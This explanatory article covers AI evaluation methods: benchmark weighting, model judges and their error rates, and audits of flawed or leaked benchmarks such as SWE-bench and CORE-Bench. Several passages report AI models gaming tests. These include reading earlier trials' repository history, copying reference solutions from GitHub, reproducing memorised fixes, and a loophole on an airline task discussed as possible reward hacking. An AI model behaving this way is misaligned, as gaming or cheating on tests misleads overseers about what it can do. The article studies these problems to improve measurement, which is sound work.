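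Whatever weights it chooses, the shop should also report the pass rate for each group. The equal-weight average doesn't show that version B is worse at the most common request. Neither average shows that the shop might do better by using version A's prompt for order status and version B's for everything else. If the software can reliably tell the requests apart, this would raise the traffic-weighted pass rate to 91.5%, higher than for either version alone.

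### GDPval, a sample of paid work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, involves the same choices on a much larger scale. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models on a broad sample of economically valuable work, so they started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. They had a language model classify each occupation's tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting by relevance, importance and frequency. The final list has 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and concierges, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

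Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and at least three people reviewed each task. The median task would take a professional four hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and a human. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The comparisons weren't fully blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

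Taking 30 tasks from each occupation is stratified sampling with equal weights, so concierges count as much as software developers in the overall score, though far more people work in software. Within an occupation, the selection isn't random, because experts chose which work to submit. The benchmark also leaves out work that requires proprietary software or personally identifiable information. The public subset covers 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count. This is a much broader sample of work than most benchmarks offer, but it includes only tasks that people could write down and share.

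Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025. Graders judged its work better than or as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the comparison with professionals. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from GDPval-AA, a version that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval. GDPval-AA compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, but the next two models were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, a model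 rated 1866 should win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model, whose rating is fixed at 1600, but the rating doesn't measure how often it would beat a professional.

GDPval's overall rates hide large differences between groups of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the output was a PDF but only 14% when it was plain text. The file format may not be the cause, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

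The overall rates also count every loss equally. Additional experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% of the failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A few such mistakes could outweigh many small improvements in formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes when they estimate how much time and money models could save.

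The tasks probably differ most from real work in being one-shot. The model gets a complete request and submits one piece of work, with no client feedback or second draft. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but the 84.9% comes from tasks that mostly state what the client wants.

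That figure may be a poor forecast for the shop's assistant, even though customer service representatives are one of the 44 occupations. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people, and the assistant spends nearly all its time talking to customers. When somebody writes "you charged me twice", the assistant first has to find out which order they mean.

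## Choosing graders and measuring their errors

The online shop now has criteria and a set of conversations, and it needs graders to decide which conversations pass. Code, model judges and people all make mistakes that affect the score, so the shop needs to know how common these mistakes are and whether they raise or lower the score.

### Code, models and people

| Grader | Cost | Consistency | Typical error | Possible job at the shop |
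|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Almost nothing | Same verdict every time | Rejects a good answer in an unexpected form | Look up whether a £40 refund exists |
| Model judge | Usually a fraction of a penny per verdict | Sometimes changes its verdict | Passes a bad answer that sounds right | Decide whether a reply explains what happens next |
| Person | Minutes of paid time | Varies with the person and the hour | Misses defects when tired | Label the examples used to check the judge |

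Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, model judges where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to check the other two. Code graders can still be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the stored answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work in, the score rose to 95%.

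Human graders are less reliable than their cost suggests. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan reports that they often agree with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, and can miss up to half the defects after reviewing hundreds of samples.

Model judges are cheap enough to run on every change. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several judges give 5,003 verdicts on material that people had already graded. A person spending a minute on each verdict would need about 83 hours. Three fast, low-priced language models cost between about $2 and $20 each for the whole set. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities rather than text, cost six cents and took 29 seconds, and in most comparisons it was not significantly less accurate.

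A vote among several judges is an unreliable way to remove errors because the judges tend to make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors Jev was most confident about and found that the language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

Splitting a criterion between graders is often the best choice. One of the shop's criteria is that the assistant "says a refund has gone through only if the payment record shows one". A model judge can check only whether the reply says a refund has gone through, and code can then compare the judge's answer with the payment record. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the statement is true, so a confident tone is less likely to mislead it.

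### Outcomes and paths

A grader can check the payment record at the end to see whether the assistant issued the refund. Anthropic found that tests requiring specific steps were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. For example, a test that requires the assistant to look up the order before reading the policy would fail an assistant that read the policy first, even though the customer got the same refund.

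The path matters when a step protects somebody. Suppose the assistant sends an £80 refund to a new card without checking who asked for it. If that person is the real customer, the final record looks correct, but skipping the check could send the next refund to a thief. The shop should therefore fail any refund that lacks an identity check, whatever the outcome. The same applies to safety rules, such as never revealing another customer's address. Speed and cost can also justify looking at the path, since an assistant that looks up the same order 30 times may reach the right outcome too slowly and expensively to be useful.

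Outcome checks can be wrong too, as in the airline case from the benchmark τ2-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a distressed customer who wants to fly two days later but has a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow passengers to change. The correct outcome under the benchmark was a refusal. Claude noticed that the policy let every passenger change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it upgraded the ticket and then moved the flights. This cost the customer more but solved the problem.

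Grading the outcome instead of the steps wouldn't have helped, because the expected outcome was an unchanged booking. The grader may have been wrong. The written policy allowed both steps, and the airline sold a more expensive ticket. If it restricts cheap tickets to encourage such sales, Claude served both the airline and the customer better than a refusal would have. But Anthropic acknowledges that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way. The final booking doesn't show which of these happened. Somebody has to read the transcript, decide whether the airline would accept what Claude did, and correct either the test case or the policy.

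### Marks, partial credit and comparisons

Most practitioners in this field prefer pass or fail to a scale. It is hard to tell a 3 from a 4, and *AI Evals* adds that reviewers choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions and that detecting a difference on a scale takes more samples. Managers sometimes ask for a scale so that they can move the pass mark later, but Yan has never seen a manager do this.

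Pass-or-fail grading can capture partial success. If a good reply should contain five facts, a grader can check each one separately and report that four are present. A team can then count a conversation as a success only if it passes every check. This standard is demanding because an assistant that passes each of five independent checks 95% of the time will pass all five only 77% of the time. The team should look at the pass rate for each check before concluding that the assistant is poor.

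Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An assistant that identifies a double charge and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is closer to working than one that fails at the first step, and an engineer needs to know that. But the customer still doesn't have the money, so the shop could report how far the assistant gets and count the conversation as a success only if it issues the refund.

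Both Anthropic and Yan advise giving each criterion its own judge. Yan has never seen a single judge work well when prompted to assess faithfulness, tone, concision and several other things at once. The evidence is mostly experience. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric, and their main conclusions held either way. Separate judges at least make it easier to see which criterion a judge is getting wrong.

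For matters of taste, choosing between two replies is often easier than deciding whether one is good enough. Yan suggests asking the judge for a win, a loss or a tie. Judges can favour a reply because of its position, so Yan runs each comparison twice with the order swapped and records a tie if the verdict flips. The shop could use this method to compare the tone of replies from two prompts. It shouldn't use the method for refunds, because the better reply may still falsely tell a customer that money is on its way.

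### Checking a judge against an expert

A model judge is a classifier, a system that sorts items into categories, and Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, recommends testing it like any other. An expert first labels real replies as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. *AI Evals* suggests 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure. The team then divides the labeled replies into three parts. A small share can go into the judge's prompt as examples. The team uses a second part, the development set, to find where the judge disagrees with the expert and to improve the prompt. It holds out the rest and uses them once, after it has stopped making changes. Reusing them during revision may produce a prompt that suits those particular replies and does worse on new ones.

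Suppose the shop's support manager labels 200 replies. Twenty go into the prompt, 90 into development and 90 into a held-out set, which contains 50 good replies and 40 bad ones. The judge passes 45 of the good replies, so its true-positive rate is 90%. It fails 28 of the bad ones, so its true-negative rate is 70%, and it wrongly passes the other 30%.

The judge and the manager agree on 73 of the 90 replies, or 81%. Husain warns against relying on accuracy of this kind. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate and never catches a bad reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

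kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The manager passes 50 of the 90 replies and the judge passes 57. If they gave out those passes at random, they would agree about 51% of the time, so

kappa = (0.811 − 0.515) ÷ (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the judge that passes everything gets 0. Yan calls 0.4 to 0.6 substantial and anything above 0.7 excellent. But kappa depends on the mix of replies as well as on the judge. With the same error rates, the shop's judge would get only about 0.34 on a set in which 95% of replies were good. The true-positive and true-negative rates transfer more easily between sets, and they show which kind of mistake the judge makes.

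*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests whether its automated grader is good enough by comparing it with three senior physicians. The physicians graded 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The grader passes if its agreement score is no lower than the bottom quarter of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error includes their average. This is a sensible approach, though a smaller sample makes the margin-of-error rule easier to satisfy.

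### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the most thoroughly studied example of a model judge working from an expert rubric. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 unique criteria (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave them points, including negative points for errors and safety risks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the most that a reply could earn (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and takes away 8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that advises emergency care but also suggests the unsafe dose gets 2 points out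 of 15, or 13%.

To test the judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether replies met 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians. The judge's macro F1, which measures how well a grader identifies "met" and "not met" verdicts and weights both equally, was 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a set of open medical models, gives a comparable figure of 0.672 for individual physicians. These results mean that GPT-4.1's verdicts are about as close to a typical physician's as another physician's are, not that GPT-4.1 is a better doctor.

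The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed most often about borderline replies and rarely about clearly good ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. The shop can still show its graders the order date and the policy.

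Human-level agreement doesn't guarantee a trustworthy score. *MeditronFO* used another model, Gemma-4-31B, as its HealthBench judge. Gemma's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.698, also higher than the physicians' own. It scored a set of answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 59.9%, while a third judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored the same answers at 69.3%. OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-120b, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge and a different set of answers, had given 53.0%.

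Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the general ones, so subtracting a constant can't convert one judge's scores to the other's. The physicians' labels cover only the general criteria, so they can't show which judge is right about the conversation-specific ones, where Gemma's leniency raised the score.

Expert criteria can also fail when a team moves them to a new setting. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and insurance rules. On criteria whose wording changed, the adapted version gave a different verdict from a plain machine translation 17.7% of the time, while simply grading again changed 7.3% of verdicts. The ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so a team that looked only at the ranking could have missed the problem. Two physicians who graded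 the same replies agreed 75.6% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51.

### Recovering the true score

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose 80 of every 100 replies from the shop's assistant are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones, which is 72, and 30% of the 20 bad ones, which is 6. It therefore reports 78% when the truth is 80%. To work backwards,

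true rate = (reported rate − share of bad replies passed) ÷ (share of good replies passed − share of bad replies passed)

which gives

(0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, and one of its examples uses a judge with the same error rates as the shop's. The score from such a judge is too high when fewer than 75% of replies are good and too low when more than 75% are.

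Correcting the score adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. The 70% true-negative rate rests on 40 replies in the held-out set and could easily be off by 14 points. If the judge grades 1,000 new replies, the shop's corrected score would be 80%, with a margin of about 13 points either way under Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If the manager had instead labelled 90 replies chosen at random and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 8 points.

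Lee and colleagues found the same result when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. For all seven, using the human labels to estimate quality directly would have been more precise than using the judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge did give a more precise estimate. For a single estimate of quality, then, a team with a mediocre judge may do better to pay people to grade a random sample. The judge is more useful for the hundreds of small comparisons that nobody has time to grade by hand, provided that its error rates stay the same from one version to the next.

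### When a new version sounds more confident

Suppose an engineer rewrites the prompt so that the assistant stops hedging and says "Your refund is on its way" instead of "I believe your refund has been processed". The judge still passes 90% of good replies, but it now passes 50% of bad ones because of the firmer tone. The share of good replies has fallen from 80% to 78%.

| | Old version | New version |
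|---|---|---|
| Good replies per 100 | 80 | 78 |
| Good replies that pass | 72 | 70.2 |
| Bad replies that pass | 6 | 11 |
| **Reported score** | **78%** | **81.2%** |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 80% | 85.3% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 80% | 78% |

The score rises by 3.2 points while the assistant gets worse by 2 points. Correcting both versions' scores with the old error rates increases the apparent gain to 5.3 points. The shop can find the true change only by measuring the judge's error rates again on the new version's replies.

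The numbers are invented, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme real case. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge scored it 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

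Several studies suggest that wording can cause such shifts. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer. On average, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers, but only about 29% when the same answers came with an ordinary explanation. The judges also accepted more right answers when given explanations, so a team that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen it fall by less than two points. Generic explanations that didn't support the particular answer didn't have this effect. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the explanations in the main test. The study used only questions about images, so the size of the effect may differ for a judge that reads refund conversations.

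Judges do not always favor more confident wording. In one set of results from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a small judge, Llama 3 8B, rejected 85% of wrong answers when they were hedged, 46% when they were plainly worded, and 59% when they were emphatic. It also rejected nearly half of the correct answers that were hedged. A prompt that only removes "I believe" from answers could therefore raise a score without improving the answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that an assertive tone shifted judges' verdicts by up to 14 percentage points under one judging procedure and by no more than 2 under another.

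The length of replies can also change between versions, and judges can favour longer ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes judges' tendency to prefer their own outputs to those of other models. If the shop switches its assistant to the model that also serves as its judge, the score may rise for that reason alone. *AI Evals* accepts using one model for both jobs as long as the judge agrees with human labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards length differs between model families, so a remedy that works for one judge may not work for another.

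The shop therefore has to recheck its judge on each new version before it trusts a comparison. A thorough check takes a lot of labeling. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 30% false-pass rate from a 50% one takes about 90 bad replies from each version, and the manager would have to read some 400 of the new version's conversations to find that many. Those labels would already be enough to estimate the new version's quality directly, to within about 4 points. Fiedler had the most success with a method that also estimates quality directly from human labels. People label a sample of each model's answers, and the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only adjust the resulting estimate, with less weight the worse the judge is.

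For everyday prompt changes, the manager can read a smaller, better-chosen set of conversations. If both versions of the prompt answered the same test cases, any change in the score comes from conversations whose verdict changed, and reading a few dozen of these will usually show whether the new passes are deserved. The manager should also read a random sample of the conversations that passed both times, because a reply can go from right to wrong without the judge changing its verdict.

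## Finding broken and leaked tests

A test case can be faulty even when its grader works as intended. Suppose one of the online shop's cases asks the assistant to refund a damaged kettle that cost £36. The employee who wrote the case deducted postage, although the shop's policy includes no such deduction. The grader therefore requires a refund of £32.50, and an assistant that follows the policy fails. In another case, the mock order record contains the note "duplicate charge, refund £40", and the assistant passes by copying it. Faults like these can make the score too low or too high, so an audit has to check passes as well as failures.

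### An audit procedure

A team can audit its suite in six steps:

1. Write a reference solution for each case and confirm that the graders pass it.
2. Inspect every case that no system passes.
3. Read transcripts of both passes and failures.
4. Have several experts review each flagged case separately.
5. Check whether the system could have memorised or looked up the answers.
6. Report the score with and without the suspect cases.

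A reference solution for the shop might be a refund that a support agent enters in the mock database by hand, plus the reply that agent would send. Anthropic recommends writing one for every case because it proves the case is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. Writing one would reveal the flaw in the kettle case within minutes, if someone other than the case's author wrote it.

The team should also submit wrong answers, because a reference solution can't reveal a grader that passes everything. *Veritas* (2026) describes such an audit of 146 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. On 24 tasks, the benchmark's database check passed an agent that did nothing. On another 33, it failed that agent but passed an answer that was close but wrong. An agent that does nothing can pass when it should have refused a request, because a proper refusal also leaves the database unchanged.

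Anthropic says that with the strongest models, a case that fails in all of many trials is more likely to be broken than too hard. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. A broken case can also have a fairly high pass rate. The research group METR found tasks in which the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions failed, so they did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

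*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts a suspected fault only if running a concrete solution reproduces it, which avoids long arguments about whether a check is too strict. Two AI models audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. On 1,091 tasks, at least one model confirmed that the tests rejected a valid fix, and on 963 both did. The shop can apply the same rule by writing a reply that any support manager would accept and seeing whether it fails the check.

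### How SWE-bench grades a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task begins with an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests.

The tests come from the project, including those the developers wrote for their own fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has resolved the issue. Others pass before and after the developers' fix and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass both kinds to get credit.

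Grading real programming work with the developers' own tests takes little effort, but the developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting. The developers decided to retire the setting and show a warning, and their test checks the exact wording of that warning. They chose the wording in a discussion that the agent can't read, so an agent could fix the problem sensibly and still fail the test.

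OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks in 2024. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each one from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Only the most severe of the three ratings counted, so one reviewer could remove a task by reporting a serious problem. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

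GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### Faults that survived the filter

In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They applied that rate to all 85 tasks and got an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, or 10% if they also applied it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

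OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

More than half of these faulty tasks, and 35.5% of all the audited tasks, had tests that required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail before the tests ran.

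In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task based on that change describes only one of the problems, but its tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

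The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. This is still higher than Epoch AI's estimate, probably because OpenAI looked at more tasks and used more reviewers. Some systems may also have passed broken tests from memory, which would have kept those tasks off Brand and Denain's list of unsolved tasks.

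The 16% figure is an incomplete count because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks can't reject every valid solution, but some may accept wrong ones.

If the 82 tasks were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

### Memorised and copied answers

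Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its issues, fixes and related discussions are all public. OpenAI warned about this when it released the Verified set in 2024.

OpenAI became suspicious of its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter had perhaps been introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to add it.

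OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the task description, the real fix and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One model judge rated how much specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the real fix when given a hint about a missing username, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix from only a task's identification number.

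These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. A model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. A model may also have seen an answer even if a probe fails to elicit it.

A team can also compare results on familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between model performance on the coding problems most and least similar to the training data. Some of that gap may be because common problems are easier. Changing the details of a case gives a cleaner comparison. If the shop changes a duplicate charge in a test case from £40 to £37 and the assistant still refunds £40, the assistant isn't reading the order record.

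Systems can also find answers while they are taking the test. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code repository's history from earlier trials. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark, one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 tasks lowers its score on the 731-task benchmark by almost 16 percentage points.

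For the shop, data left in the database from the previous trial is probably a bigger danger than leaks through training data. If the last trial left a £40 refund in the database, the next one can pass without the assistant doing anything. The team should restore the database before every trial. It should also keep its test cases off public websites and out of the examples in the assistant's prompt. For cases that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers filter a file out of their training data.

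### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor built by the data company Scale AI. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks often need changes to several files and come with requirements written by people. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's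 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Most of the problems were of four types, all of which could occur in the shop's suite:

| Fault | Usual effect | Possible example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Good answers fail | The grader wants the word "refunded" and rejects "credited" |
| Underspecified instructions | Good answers fail | The assistant has to offer a discount code that nobody told it about |
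| Tests that check too little | Incomplete answers pass | The grader looks for a refund but not for the right amount |
| Misleading instructions | Good answers fail | The policy in the prompt allows 30 days, and the grader allows 14 |

The human reviewers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while the pipeline found them in 4.1%. These faults are easy to miss because nobody complains when a test passes.

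The 80.3% score amounts to 587 passed tasks, but the pipeline counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Weak tests, lucky guesses, memory and copying could all have contributed.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells coding models and competes on the same benchmarks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the company withdrew its recommendation as it released its GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either of its 2026 audits. Outsiders can therefore check the pylint example but not the 59.4% figure.

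Other groups found similar problems. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a test by Datacurve, which has an interest in the result because it makes a rival benchmark. On 30 randomly chosen tasks, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions that a model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes another project that collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests enforced details that the task didn't specify.

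Scale AI, which had more reason than anyone to defend the benchmark, gave the most informative reply. Working with Reflection AI, it repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, but 228 of the repairs fixed problems with the grading software or the test environment, such as scripts that ran far more tests than they needed to. Faults of the kinds OpenAI describes affected 190 tasks. That is 26% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's 30%, though the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

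Dan and colleagues used AI models to flag suspect tasks and had people decide whether the flags were right. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often when a model had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. A team that accepted every flag would therefore throw away good cases, but models are useful for a first pass over a large suite. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for this purpose.

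To test a repair, the engineers had a second engineer write a solution from the new instructions alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the instructions led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the test required "Sample". After the engineers added an instruction to drop ".app", five systems solved the task, which none had solved in the earlier runs.

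Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4%), and other leading systems solved the remaining four between them. The strongest systems' remaining failures on the old version are therefore weak evidence of what those systems can't do. Dan and colleagues blocked access to GitHub during the test, but they can't rule out memorisation, since the fixes were public before the models were trained.

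### CORE-Bench, where faults worked in both directions

The software that runs an agent can distort a score as much as the tests can. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the maintainers' standard agent software and 78% with Claude Code. Fixing the grading then raised the score to 95%, as the maintainers report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

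The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on how much the results varied. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was almost zero, so tiny differences counted as errors. Some questions were also ambiguous. After checking the answers by hand, they gave Claude credit on eight tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

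The larger gain doesn't mean that the standard software was faulty. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, scored almost 10 points higher with it than with Claude Code. A team that tests a new model in software built for an old one may be measuring how well the model fits the software.

These repairs all concerned answers that the grader had wrongly failed. A later study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), also looked at passes. The researchers had a language model read the agents' logs to check whether those that failed had done the work correctly and whether those that passed had reproduced the paper. They then read all the failures and everything the model had flagged.

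Fifteen of the 45 tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts, with four tasks in both groups. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a graph. An agent could guess it without running the paper's code, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7%. The drop from 95% may be due to chance, since the tasks are different and the margin of error runs from 76% to 96%.

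The maintainers could hardly have found most of these faults when they built the benchmark. The best agents at the time scored about 20%, and many got stuck installing software before they could find a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader rejected. One audit at launch isn't enough, because a more capable system will reach parts of the test that no earlier system reached.

### Should every score come with an audit trail?

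Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for published results. With each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part. The rule would also cover companies' private benchmarks.

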